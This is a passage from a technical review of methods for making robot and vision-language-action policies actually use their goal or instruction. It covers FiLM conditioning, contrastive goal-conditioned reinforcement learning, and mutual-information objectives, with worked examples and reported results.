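It is uncertain whether this result transfers to robots, because the method searches for the best code for each new shape, while a robot has to use the goal it receives. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a hypernetwork fits the training codes closely but little constrains the weights it generates for codes between them.

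Kirchmeyer and colleagues guard against this in their models of physical systems. Their hypernetwork starts from weights shared by all systems and adds a correction for each one, with a penalty on the size of the correction. They report better results than with a FiLM-based method. In a goal-conditioned policy, the same penalty could keep responses to new goals sensible, but it would also favour weights that hardly change with the goal.

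### FiLM policies that still ignore the goal

The strongest reason to doubt these designs is that they can all ignore the goal. FiLM can learn the same scale and shift for every instruction, and a hypernetwork can output the same weights. Training doesn't penalize this when each scene comes with one instruction, because the proof by Li and colleagues makes no assumption about the architecture. FiLM is therefore unlikely to fix the failures on the LIBERO suites with one task per scene.

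ACT used FiLM in its image encoder but still ignored its goal on the pot task, where it approached the right food in 8 of 24 trials, which is chance. On the scooping task, the same design chose correctly in 11 of 12 trials. A shortage of data can't explain the failure on the pot task, which had more than six times as many demonstrations per target.

The layouts may explain this. In the pot task, Kim and colleagues moved the foods over a 45 by 20 centimetre area, but for scooping they describe varying only the positions of the bowl and the spoon, so the ingredient containers seem to have stayed in place. If the raisins are always in the same place, the policy only has to map the word "raisins" to a fixed movement, which even a single concatenating layer can do. In the pot task it had to find the named food in the image, as in the example of the swapped cups.

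OpenVLA-OFT's failures without FiLM were probably not due to a lack of capacity. It has 7.5 billion parameters, yet without FiLM it failed even on the scooping task, which the much smaller ACT and Diffusion Policy handled well. More data of the same kind did not help either. The team had collected 300 demonstrations for the pot task because they first hoped that quantity would fix the problem.

A better explanation is that the data puts only weak pressure on the network to use the instruction. The pot demonstrations do contain contrast, but probably only briefly. An episode lasts 400 steps, or 16 action chunks, and the instruction may matter for only one of them, after which the wrist cameras show which food the arm is approaching. In that case, with three equally common foods, ignoring the instruction adds $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, to the loss at that chunk and about 0.07 nats averaged over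 the episode. A network can reach a low training loss without reducing such a small term. FiLM gives the instruction a more direct route to the features that matter, so even weak pressure may be enough.

Plain tokens can also be enough when the model has learned from more varied data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT without FiLM on the 50,000 demonstrations of Bridge, the public dataset that CAST also used. When the instruction named one of two objects, the model scored 90 per cent at putting the right cup on a plate and 75 per cent at lifting the right food, compared with 85 and 90 per cent for the original OpenVLA. Kim and colleagues suggest that it follows language well on Bridge because the base model already did, but they leave open why FiLM was necessary on ALOHA. Kadam and Parsa, working with a UR5 robot arm, describe the use of FiLM as dependent on the task and setup.

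If a policy fails the changed-goal test, the next step is to check whether the demonstrations show different actions for different goals in similar scenes. If they don't, a new architecture won't help, and the effort should go into the data. If they do and the policy still picks objects at random, adding FiLM to the image encoder is worth trying before a hypernetwork, because FiLM is the only one of these designs that has taken a policy from chance to reliable choice among named targets in a real-robot experiment.

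## Training with contrastive goal objectives

Behaviour cloning penalises a policy for ignoring its goal only where the goal helps to predict the recorded action. A contrastive objective instead gives a network a state, an action and several candidate goals, and trains it to pick the goal that the action led to.

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, built a complete reinforcement-learning algorithm on this task, with no reward function. One encoder turns the state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns the goal into a list $\psi(g)$ of the same length. The score $f(s,a,g)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$ is called the critic. A separate network, the actor, is the goal-conditioned policy. Training repeats four steps:

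1. The robot pursues goals and stores its trajectories.
2. For each of $B$ recorded state-action pairs, the algorithm draws a later state from the same trajectory as the matching goal, as in hindsight relabelling. The delay is random and averages 100 steps at the paper's usual settings.
3. The encoders learn to score each pair higher with its own goal than with the goals of the other pairs in the batch.
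4. The actor learns to choose actions that score highly with the goal it receives.

For the third step, the main version of the algorithm makes a yes-or-no judgement about each combination of pair and goal. A variant uses the InfoNCE loss, which most later work adopted:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the correct goal out of the $B$ goals in the batch.

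In a batch of two from the cups example, one gripper moved left and ended at the left-hand cup, and the other moved right and ended at the right-hand cup. A critic that ignores the goal gives both goals the same probability, so its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If matching pairs score 2 and mismatched pairs score 0, the correct goal gets probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88 per cent, and the loss is 0.127.

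A critic that ignores the goal generally has a loss of $\ln B$, which is 5.55 for a batch of 256. No critic can do better if all the goals in the batch are identical, but if they differ and the state or action provides information about them, a critic can lower its loss by using the goal.

### What the score measures

Fix a state-action pair. Its matching goal comes from $p(g \mid s,a)$, the distribution of states that follow the pair, and the other goals come from $p(g)$, the distribution over the whole dataset. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the matching one is

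$$\frac{p(g_i \mid s,a)/p(g_i)}{\sum_j p(g_j \mid s,a)/p(g_j)}.$$

InfoNCE is lowest when the critic's probabilities equal these, which requires

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} + h(s,a).$$

The extra term $h$ can be any function of the state and action, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $h$ doesn't vary with the action, the highest-scoring action is the one most likely to lead to the commanded goal, since $p(g)$ is also the same for every action.

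The loss does nothing to stop $h$ from varying with the action, however. Suppose the critic adds 5 to every score for moving right:

| Action | Score with left-hand cup | Score with right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | 2 | 0 |
| Move right | 5 | 7 |

The InfoNCE loss is still 0.127 because each row has the same gap as before, so the critic distinguishes the goals as well as it did. But an actor that maximises the score now moves right for both goals, so the trained policy does not depend on the goal.

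Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty to prevent this. For each state-action pair, the penalty is the square of the logarithm of the sum of $e^f$ over the goals. It is 4.5 for the first row and 50.8 for the inflated second row. Another remedy is to add a loss in the opposite direction, which trains the critic to identify which action led to a given goal. That loss would be 1.52 for the table above. The yes-or-no version of the critic has no free term, because its loss applies to each score separately.

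### Why the actor can still ignore the goal

The critic can also identify the goal from the state alone. The ideal score splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \log\frac{p(g \mid s)}{p(g)} + \log\frac{p(a \mid s,g)}{p(a \mid s)}.$$

Only the second part depends on the action. Averaged over the data, the two parts are $I(S;G)$ and $I(A;G \mid S)$, and the contrastive loss rewards the critic for capturing their sum. If every kitchen recording ends with a closed oven and every workshop recording ends with a lifted hammer, the critic can also take the scene shortcut, matching goals to rooms and reaching the lowest possible loss without using the action. Its scores then don't vary with the action, so they can't guide the actor's choice.

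Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, measured how much actions help a critic identify future states. They trained critics on noisy recordings of a simulated arm moving a cube, and counted how often each critic picked the correct future state from a batch. Adding one action to the critic's input raised its accuracy by only about 4.5 percentage points compared with the state alone, while adding a sequence of 30 actions raised it by about 9.5 points. In noisy data, a single action gives little information about where the robot is heading, and several actions together give more.

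The goals used to train the actor also matter. The original algorithm pairs each state with a goal drawn at random from the stored data, so the actor practises many goals from similar states, including goals that the recorded trajectory never approached. Behaviour cloning uses only the goals that the data pair with each state. When Eysenbach and colleagues instead trained the actor on future states from the same trajectory, it consistently performed poorly. They suggest that such goals are too easy. These goals are also predictable from the current state, so an actor trained on them has less need of its goal input.

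Bortkiewicz and colleagues and several other teams later trained the actor on future states and still got good results. Their tasks and networks differ from the original ones, and the original comparison measured success rather than dependence on the goal. Training the actor on random goals is a sensible first choice for a policy that must follow changed goals.

With a fixed dataset, the actor also needs protection from actions that the data never contain, because the critic's scores for them are guesses. Eysenbach and colleagues add behaviour cloning to the actor's objective:

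$$(1-\lambda)\,f(s,a,g) + \lambda\log\pi(a_{\text{rec}} \mid s,g),$$

where $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded action. The second term pulls the policy back towards the recordings, along with whatever shortcut they allow. A robot that collects its own data can try actions that the recordings lack.

### The first experiments, and a temporal-difference version

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated arms and a four-legged robot. On two tasks with camera images, pushing a puck and moving a block between bins, it succeeded less than half the time, but none of the baselines made any progress. The policies were sometimes fragile. In another pushing task, changing the table from white to yellow cut success from 78 per cent to zero.

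The original critic learns only from outcomes that followed a recorded action. If the current policy would behave differently after that action, those outcomes are out of date. The critic also mixes runs that pursued different goals, so it estimates the chance of reaching $g$ if the robot later behaves like an average of its goal-directed policies. Eysenbach and colleagues prove approximate policy improvement only if the algorithm discards runs that would have been much more or less likely under the goal they reached than under the goal they pursued. In practice this filter could hurt performance, so they left it out.

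Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, addressed the outdated outcomes with a temporal-difference version called TD InfoNCE. It breaks the future into the next state and everything after it. Let $\ell(g)$ be the InfoNCE loss for one pair $(s,a)$ when $g$ is the correct answer. The new loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma\, w(s',a',g)\,\ell(g),$$

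averaged over the data, where $s'$ is the recorded next state, $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take there, and $g$ is a state drawn at random from the data. The weight $w$ is the critic's own estimate of how much more likely $g$ is to follow $(s',a')$ than to turn up at random. In a batch of two with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 1.76 and 0.24. The first term uses what happened, and the second uses what the critic predicts would happen under the current policy.

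This lets the critic join parts of different trajectories. In a small grid world, the method found routes between starts and goals that no single trajectory connected. It matched the accuracy of the original InfoNCE version with about 6,500 transitions instead of 10 million. The gains were smaller in AntMaze, an offline benchmark in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of the six AntMaze tasks.

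| Maze | Cloning without a goal | Cloning with a goal | Contrastive method | TD InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 54.6 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| Medium | 0.0 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 86.8 |
| Large | 0.0 | 32.4 | 48.6 | 47.0 |

The first column gives a rough check on how well success indicates that a policy uses its goal. In the U-shaped maze, a policy that receives no goal succeeds more than half the time, so a high score there is weak evidence of goal use. In the larger mazes, the policy without a goal never succeeds.

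Zheng and colleagues also changed the actor's objective to maximise the probability of the commanded goal relative to other states in the batch, which cancels the free term $h$. In the table with the inflated row, moving left gives the left-hand cup a probability of 88 per cent and moving right gives it 12 per cent, so the actor chooses correctly. The method is more complex, has more hyperparameters, and still struggled on the hardest camera-based tasks.

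### Faster simulation and its limits

Bortkiewicz and colleagues' benchmark, JaxGCRL, runs both the simulator and the training on one GPU. Ten million steps with the four-legged robot take about ten minutes, up to 22 times faster than the original code. This speed let them compare ten contrastive losses. InfoNCE and its close relatives did about equally well, while the original binary classification loss was among the worst.

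Their standard setup scores a pair by the negative distance between $\phi(s,a)$ and $\psi(g)$ and applies InfoNCE in both directions. In theory, using both directions already removes the free term, but they still penalise it and call the penalty essential. Larger networks helped in most environments, especially with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations. Distance scoring worked best for locomotion, but with 300 million steps of data, an inner product worked best for pushing a ball.

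Even with large networks and 300 million steps, the best agent spent less than half of each episode at the goal on seven tasks. The simulated humanoid threw itself at the target and fell over. A success rate that counts any contact with the goal region doesn't measure whether the agent stays there, so Bortkiewicz and colleagues also report the time spent near the goal.

Korniak and colleagues had the critic score three consecutive actions instead of one, and had the actor output all three. The average success rate was 93 per cent higher than with the single-action version across 11 online tasks, and 32 per cent higher across 18 offline manipulation datasets. Most of the offline gain came from noisy recordings. On noisy versions of a button puzzle, average success rose from 9 to 34 per cent, while on the cleaner versions it went from 29 to 28 per cent. Success fell on some individual datasets,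 in one case from 86 to 74 per cent.

In the noisy cube dataset, the critic's accuracy kept rising as its input sequence grew to 30 actions, but the policy's success peaked at about 72 per cent with five actions and fell almost to zero with 30. To find the cause, the team trained a second critic with a five-action input to imitate the scores of the long-sequence critic, then trained a policy on it. Success recovered to about 50 per cent, so the long-sequence critic had contained usable information about the goal that the original actor failed to extract. A critic's accuracy at matching goals is therefore not a reliable measure of whether the policy follows them.

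### Giving the actor a direction

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, changed the actor's goal input instead. A contrastive actor normally receives the goal as raw coordinates. If the goal lies behind a wall, the coordinates point through the wall, although the critic's encoder may have learned from trajectories that the route goes around it. The new actor receives the displacement

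$$v = \psi(g) - \psi(q(s)),$$

where $q(s)$ extracts the current position of whatever has to reach the goal, such as the robot or the object it is pushing. The method splits $v$ into a direction and a distance. The subtraction combines the goal with the state before the actor's first layer, so the actor doesn't have to learn that combination from the two raw inputs.

During data collection, the method also replaces the final goal with a waypoint, a previously visited state that the critic's goal encoder rates as similar to the goal. It chooses a new waypoint every 25 steps. The team also tested a version that always collects data towards the final goal. The table shows percentage success rates on six of the nine tasks.

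| Task | Raw goal | Direction, with waypoints | Direction, without waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, U-shaped maze | 40.8 | 55.0 | 46.2 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, easy | 4.4 | 55.4 | 74.2 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, hard | 28.8 | 47.7 | 69.0 |
| Four-legged robot, movable block | 45.6 | 42.7 | 19.5 |
| Four-legged robot, pushing a ball | 22.6 | 12.9 | 21.4 |

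The direction accounts for most of the gain in the cylinder tasks. It makes the actor slightly larger, but a raw-goal actor with the same number of parameters reached only 4.7 per cent on the easy cylinder task. Waypoints help when the robot rarely reaches the final goal early in training, but they hurt on the ball task, where collecting data towards the final goal instead nearly closed the gap to the raw-goal method.

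### Evidence that the actor uses its goal

Most of these results are success rates at goals sampled by the benchmark, which give some evidence of dependence on the goal. In JaxGCRL's simplest task for the four-legged robot, the goal is a random point on a circle around the start, so a policy that ignores the goal would usually miss it. The benchmark's two-legged running task has only two possible goals, so such a policy could reach the right one half the time.

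The scene does not predict the goal in such tasks, so the policy cannot use it as a shortcut. High success therefore shows that contrastive training can teach a policy to reach many goals when the goals vary independently of the scene. It is much weaker evidence that the method would repair a policy whose training scenes predict their goals.

Swaminathan and colleagues came closer to a changed-goal test. In trained policies for a wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze, they changed only the direction input, keeping the distance and starting conditions the same. Success fell from 45.8 to 0.2 per cent when they reversed the direction. In a puck-pushing task it fell from 35.9 to 2.9 per cent, although the robot still touched the puck often. These results show that the direction has a large causal effect on what the actor does. But the team scored these runs on the original goal, so a policy that responded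 to the new input with useless motion would also have failed. A full test would also score whether the robot reached the new goal.

Another of their experiments held the state fixed and changed the target, for 20,000 start-goal pairs in each of three policies. When the new target was halfway along the shortest route to the original goal, the actor should have kept much the same action, and it did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.789 between the two actions (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). When the new target was equally far away but off the route, the average was −0.072. This is better evidence of goal dependence than a success rate, because the action changed when the new target required a different route and mostly stayed the same when it did not. However, the environment was a point moving in a plane, and the team compared the actions with the route to the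 original goal, not with the best route to the off-route target.

The waypoints also give the robot practice at switching goals, because its target can change every 25 steps during data collection. The final evaluation keeps one goal for the whole episode, so it doesn't measure whether this practice helps the robot switch goals.

A contrastive policy can also take its goal from a demonstration. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) trains a second network to infer a trajectory's goal, then commands the policy to reach it. The network makes a separate estimate from each state and action in the demonstration and multiplies the estimates. This assumes that each step gives independent evidence about the goal, and it worked better than a network that processed the whole trajectory at once.

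Wantlin and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations towards 2,000 sampled goals in each environment, and it earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than the earlier zero-shot methods they compared it with. This score depends on both inferring the goal and reaching it, so it doesn't isolate the policy's response to its goal input. Their method also doesn't assume, as most earlier experiments did, that the robot practises on the same distribution of goals as the test. It chooses the stored state that the robot has visited least, according to a density estimate, as the next practice goal.

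### What the training costs

Online contrastive training needs a simulator in practice. Swaminathan and colleagues used 50 or 100 million steps per task, and at 20 actions a second, 50 million steps would take a real robot 29 days of continuous operation. Offline training avoids this but depends on what the recordings contain. Korniak and colleagues ran one million updates with batches of 1,024, which took about three hours per run on one processor. They tuned the weight of the cloning term separately for each environment.

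Online runs usually use batches of 256. Larger batches give the critic more wrong goals to reject. They also raise the limit on InfoNCE's lower bound on the information between the state-action pair and the goal, which can't exceed $\ln B$ nats for batch size $B$. For a batch of 256, the limit is 5.55 nats.

Results also vary a lot between runs. On the hard cylinder task, Swaminathan and colleagues' raw-goal baseline averaged 28.8 per cent over five training runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 32.4 points. The version with directions but no waypoints reached the goal at least once in 38 of 45 runs, and the version with waypoints did so in all 45. Wantlin and colleagues report that unstable training limited how long they could run their maze experiments. A builder should do at least five runs before trusting a comparison between two contrastive methods.

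### Instructions in place of goal states

All the methods above use goals that are states or parts of states. Bortkiewicz and colleagues list this as a limitation because some goals are hard to express as a single state. For a VLA, one could replace $\psi(g)$ with a sentence encoder. Each matching pair would then combine an observation and action chunk with the instruction from the same demonstration.

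A batch with few distinct instructions is less useful than its size suggests. With ten equally common instructions, a batch of 256 contains about 26 copies of each, and for each example plain InfoNCE treats the other 25 copies of its instruction as wrong answers. Even a perfect critic has a loss of about 3.3, compared with 5.55 for one that ignores the goal. The difference is about $\ln 10$, the most information that ten instructions can provide. The builder should exclude copies and paraphrases of the correct instruction from the wrong answers.

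The critic can also match sentences to scenes, as it could match goals to the kitchen and the workshop, so the wrong instructions must be feasible in the same scene. Training with a contrastive loss therefore still requires counterfactual data.

CounterAlign, by Kondoh and colleagues, applies this idea to a policy first trained by imitation. It uses the binary form of the contrastive loss to train a classifier that separates matching pairs of action and instruction from mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs accounted for 10 of the 16 points that CounterAlign added to π0.5's success on changed tasks, which suggests that they taught the policy something about its instructions. However, the classifier could have recognised some mismatched pairs from the scene.

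A contrastive loss is less useful when the actions are poor, as Xu, Jiang and colleagues found when a policy imitated its own relabelled runs. Matching an instruction to a clumsy motion teaches the policy to repeat that motion when given that instruction.

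## Rewarding mutual information between goal and action

The InfoNCE loss gives a lower bound on the information that a state and action carry about the goal. A builder can also put information into the training objective directly, as a bonus or a penalty. For this, it helps to write the conditional mutual information as an average that an algorithm can estimate one step at a time:

$$I(A;G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,g)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right], \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s,g).$$

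The goal-free policy $\bar\pi$ averages the policy over goals, which gives the best prediction an observer could make of the next action without knowing the goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum P\ln(P/Q)$ is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. In the cups example with equally common goals, the goal-free policy moves each way half the time. The divergence from $\bar\pi$ is $\ln(1/0.5)$, or 0.693 nats, for a policy that always goes to the named cup, and zero for a policy that ignores the goal.

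### Revealing or hiding the goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, added this divergence to the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t,g)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

A positive $\beta$ rewards the agent for acting differently under different goals, and a negative $\beta$ penalizes this. The update also directly changes the policy at the current state to increase or decrease the divergence there.

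They tested both signs in a five-by-five grid with a goal in each top corner. With $\beta = 0.025$, the agent stepped towards the correct side on its first move from every starting square. With $\beta = -0.025$, it went straight up for as long as it could before turning, without lengthening its route. A second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first, took about 30 per cent longer to reach it when the first agent hid the goal.

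In a second game the agent could hide its goal only by giving up reward. It could take a key that fitted one door, or walk further for a master key that fitted both. With $\beta = -0.25$ it learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. A positive $\beta$ is useful on a robot arm, because a person who sees early which object the arm is heading for has more time to stop a mistake.

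Strouse and colleagues compute the goal-free policy by averaging over goals with their overall frequencies $p(g)$ rather than their frequencies at the current state, $p(g \mid s)$, which matters for switching goals. Suppose the gripper is at +0.5, halfway to the right-hand cup, and only reaches that point when the goal is "right". Averaging with $p(g \mid s)$ then gives a goal-free policy identical to the policy for "right", so the bonus is zero whatever the policy would do given the goal "left". With $p(g)$, the bonus still rewards a different response to "left". The resulting bonus is never lower than the true mutual information, and it is closer to what a changed-goal test measures.

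### Penalising the same quantity

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) only penalizes mutual information between goal and action, and does so for a different purpose, to teach an agent habits that work for many goals and have it consult the goal only where it must. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, the walk up the stem is the same for both goals, so the agent needs goal information only at the junction. The paper calls such places decision states.

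Averaging over goals takes a lot of computation when there are many of them, so InfoBot limits how much information about the goal reaches the policy. An encoder turns the state and goal into a random code $Z$, and the policy chooses its action from the state and $Z$ alone. Given the state, the action can't carry more information about the goal than $Z$ does, so penalizing the information $Z$ carries about the goal also limits $I(A;G \mid S)$.

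Goyal and colleagues trained an agent in two-room mazes and tested it in mazes of ten small rooms. It solved nearly all of them, while a standard goal-conditioned agent solved fewer than half. They then froze the encoder and rewarded a new agent for visiting states where the encoder's output depended on the goal, instead of penalizing this dependence. This led the new agent to junctions it had not explored.

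The penalty can reduce accuracy if it is too large. Suppose an agent choosing between two cups gets a reward of 1 for reaching the named cup and 0 otherwise, minus $\beta$ per nat of information its action carries about the goal. The best policy then picks the named cup with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\beta})$, which is 88 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 73 per cent at $\beta = 1$. In a scene with only one task, using the goal adds no reward, so the best policy ignores it. InfoBot's result is evidence about new mazes, and I would not expect it to carry over to a policy that already neglects its instruction, which needs a reward for this information instead of a penalty.

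Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, also penalised mutual information, but to protect privacy. They trained policies whose actions reveal little about a sensitive variable, such as an employee's medical status. They point out that deleting the variable from the policy's input is not enough, since other inputs may correlate with it. In the scene shortcut, a similar correlation makes a policy that ignores its goal appear to depend on it. If a goal-blind policy closes ovens in kitchens and lifts hammers in workshops, its actions reveal the goal, and $I(A;G)$ is 0.693 nats when the two rooms are equally common. Estimates of goal dependence therefore have to condition on the scene, which gives $I(A;G \mid S) = 0$ for this policy.

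### The wrong cup scores as well as the right one

Even with the scene held fixed, information doesn't distinguish right responses from wrong ones. With equally common goals, a policy that picks the named cup 90 per cent of the time scores the same as one that picks the wrong cup 90 per cent of the time:

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

An information bonus would also make the second policy worse. If $p$ is the probability of picking the named cup, the information changes with $p$ at the rate $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.1$ the rate is −2.20, so the policy earns a bigger bonus by picking the wrong cup more often. With a task reward of 1 for the right cup, the expected task reward rises with $p$ at a rate of 1. The bonus therefore outweighs the task reward whenever $\beta$ exceeds 0.455, and training ends with the policy picking the wrong cup every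 time. A smaller $\beta$ avoids this unless $p$ starts even lower.

Wu (2021), in *Reinforced Natural Language Interfaces via Entropy Decomposition*, rewarded a speaker for the information its message carried about a listener's choice. Both saw two images, but only the speaker knew which was the target, and the listener had to pick it from the speaker's description. The information reward alone gave the worst results, below even a speaker trained only on human descriptions, while combining it with the task reward gave the best. Wu's explanation is that a message scores highly whenever it changes the listener's choice, even for the worse.

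The combination cancelled the harm and also improved the speaker's descriptions. After training on human descriptions alone, the speaker could name an object's colour but not its location. With the information term added, it began to describe location as well. So the term can push a model to use a distinction it has neglected, provided something else determines which response is correct. That condition held in Chen and colleagues' measurements, where information correlated with steerability.

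### Information between the goal and the state reached

One way to supply the missing direction is to measure information about the outcome instead of the action. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, built an agent called DISCERN that learns to reach goal images without any external reward. It maximises $I(G;S_T)$, the information between the goal and the state reached after $T$ steps:

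1. The algorithm draws a goal image at random from a store of the agent's past observations.
2. The agent acts for $T$ steps.
3. A classifier looks at the final state and tries to identify the goal among several decoys from the same store.
4. The agent's reward is the cosine similarity between the encodings of the final state and the goal, or zero if the similarity is negative.

The classifier and the policy improve together. The reward comes to reflect the parts of the image the agent can control, so if a goal image shows an object the agent can't move, the agent matches the rest as closely as it can. Warde-Farley and colleagues report that the agent learned to reach varied goals in Atari games, simulated control tasks and a 3D maze environment.

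DISCERN is much less prone to the two-cups problem than a bonus on actions, because the final state and the goal pass through the same encoder. An image always has a similarity of 1 with itself, the maximum. If the goal shows the gripper at the right-hand cup and the policy goes left, a decoy showing the left-hand cup scores 1, and the true goal can at best tie with it. For some runs, DISCERN also replaces the original goal afterwards with a state from near the end of the run, which trains the encoder on pairs where the robot reached the goal.

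Instructions have no built-in match to camera images, so the two need separate encoders. Maximizing mutual information alone doesn't stop those encoders from pairing "left" with the right-hand cup, so a VLA has to learn the correct pairing from demonstrations.

### LangForce's likelihood ratio

Estimating the divergence for a VLA is awkward, because a flow-matching policy doesn't directly output the probability of an action. One has to sample. At the 32 action chunks per instruction that Chen and colleagues used, ten instructions need 320 chunks at every state. Bayes' rule offers another route. For an image $v$, an instruction $\ell$ and an action $a$,

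$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid v,\ell)}{p(a \mid v)} = \ln\frac{p(\ell \mid v,a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

The conditional mutual information between instruction and action, given the scene, measures how much easier it is, on average over the data, to guess the instruction after seeing the action. If the instruction is equally likely to name the left or right cup, a move to the right raises the probability of "right" from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.693 nats in log-probability. If the scene already determines the instruction, the gain is zero.

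Lian and colleagues built LangForce on this ratio. They add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to a vision-language model, and the action network reads only those tokens. Each token in the model can attend only to earlier ones, so the position of the queries controls what information they contain. Training runs the model in two branches:

- The vision-only branch has the order image, queries, instruction. The queries see the image but not the instruction, and the action network learns from them to estimate $p(a \mid v)$.
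- The full branch has the order image, instruction, queries. It learns $\pi(a \mid v,\ell)$, and the robot uses only this branch at run time.

Both branches learn to predict the demonstrated action, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The vision-only branch's action loss does not update the vision-language model, so the shared layers can't learn the shortcut from it. A third term, with weight 0.1, is a proxy for the likelihood ratio. It rewards the model for predicting the instruction from the image and the queries in the vision-only branch, and subtracts a baseline prediction that produces no gradient.

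I think this third term is a poor stand-in for the ratio. The queries in that branch have seen neither the instruction nor the demonstrated action. Once the image is known, they can't add any information about the instruction, so what the term actually trains is prediction of the instruction from the scene. Lian and colleagues tried an explicit loss of that kind as a control and warn that it can sharpen the shortcut. Their own full method nevertheless did much better than the control, as their results on SimplerEnv, a simulated test of policies trained on real recordings, show:

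| Version | Average success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Baseline VLA | 55.2 |
| Baseline plus instruction prediction from the image | 56.9 |
| Baseline plus action queries | 57.5 |
| Both branches, no ratio term | 61.3 |
| Ratio term, no action loss in the vision-only branch | 63.3 |
| Full LangForce | 66.5 |

More than half of the 11.3-point gain appeared before the ratio term was added. The term's weight also matters, since tripling it to 0.3 brought success back down to 61.6 per cent. The term may help by preserving the model's language ability. The team reports that LangForce could still answer text questions after robot training, while the baseline produced gibberish.

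Their other evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On LIBERO-Goal, they measured each model's error in predicting the instruction from the image, which was 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the baseline. They interpret the higher number as healthy uncertainty about the task. But the uncertainty among ten equally common instructions is only 2.30 nats in total, so both models predict the sentence very poorly, and the difference is little evidence of whether either one relies on the scene.

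LangForce outperformed its baseline on all the standard tests. It scored 52.6 per cent against 47.8 on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and 99.4 against 97.4 on LIBERO-Goal. On a real robot arm, after training on four vegetables in one scene, it picked and placed the named vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, against 71 for the baseline. These counts don't separate wrong choices from failed grasps. With a block of a colour absent from the robot's training demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, the baseline in 2 and π0.5 in 7.

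### Splitting the policy into a prior and a likelihood

The same rule suggests a different design. Xu and colleagues, in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, write the policy as a product,

$$\pi(a \mid v,\ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\,L(\ell \mid v,a).$$

In BayesVLA, the vision-action prior $\pi^p$ describes which actions are sensible in the scene, and the likelihood $L$ picks out those that fit the instruction. BayesVLA trains the two factors one after the other and uses no information bonus.

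The cups example shows how multiplying the prior by the likelihood can succeed or fail. If 95 per cent of the demonstrations go left, the prior gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.05. When the instruction is to go right, a perfect likelihood still sends the gripper there, because it multiplies the probability of the leftward move by zero. A likelihood that favours the correct move by only nine to one gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.32. If no demonstration ever went right, the prior for that cup is zero, so the product is zero whatever the likelihood.

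For reaching and grasping, BayesVLA follows the formula closely. An existing model proposes many possible grasps from the image, and a small network scores each one against the instruction. For the motion after the grasp, a diffusion model first trains on half of the data without seeing the instructions. The team then freezes most of this model, adds attention layers that read the instruction, and trains those layers and the output layer on the other half. They argue that, with the prior frozen, the remaining error can fall only if the new layers use the language. This claim is too strong, because the new layers also receive image features and could use those to reduce the error.

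The theory also wrongly assumes that $I(a;\ell \mid f(v)) \le I(a;\ell \mid v)$, where $f(v)$ is the frozen features. Discarding part of $v$ can increase the information that the instruction $\ell$ gives about the action $a$. For example, if the colour of the table reveals which cup to take, the instruction adds nothing once the image is known. If $f$ drops the colour, the instruction adds up to 0.693 nats. This increase would help the method, but training a prior to predict actions from images encourages it to keep the colour.

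The version that most literally multiplied the prior by the likelihood did worst. It used the gradient of a separately trained likelihood classifier to steer the prior's motion, and its success rate was 0 per cent on all four suites of the simulated pick-and-place test. The chosen design succeeded 84 per cent of the time with familiar objects and 56 per cent with unfamiliar ones, compared with 48 and 38 per cent for π0.5. After one demonstration of each new task, π0.5 caught up on unfamiliar objects, scoring 82 per cent to the chosen design's 80.

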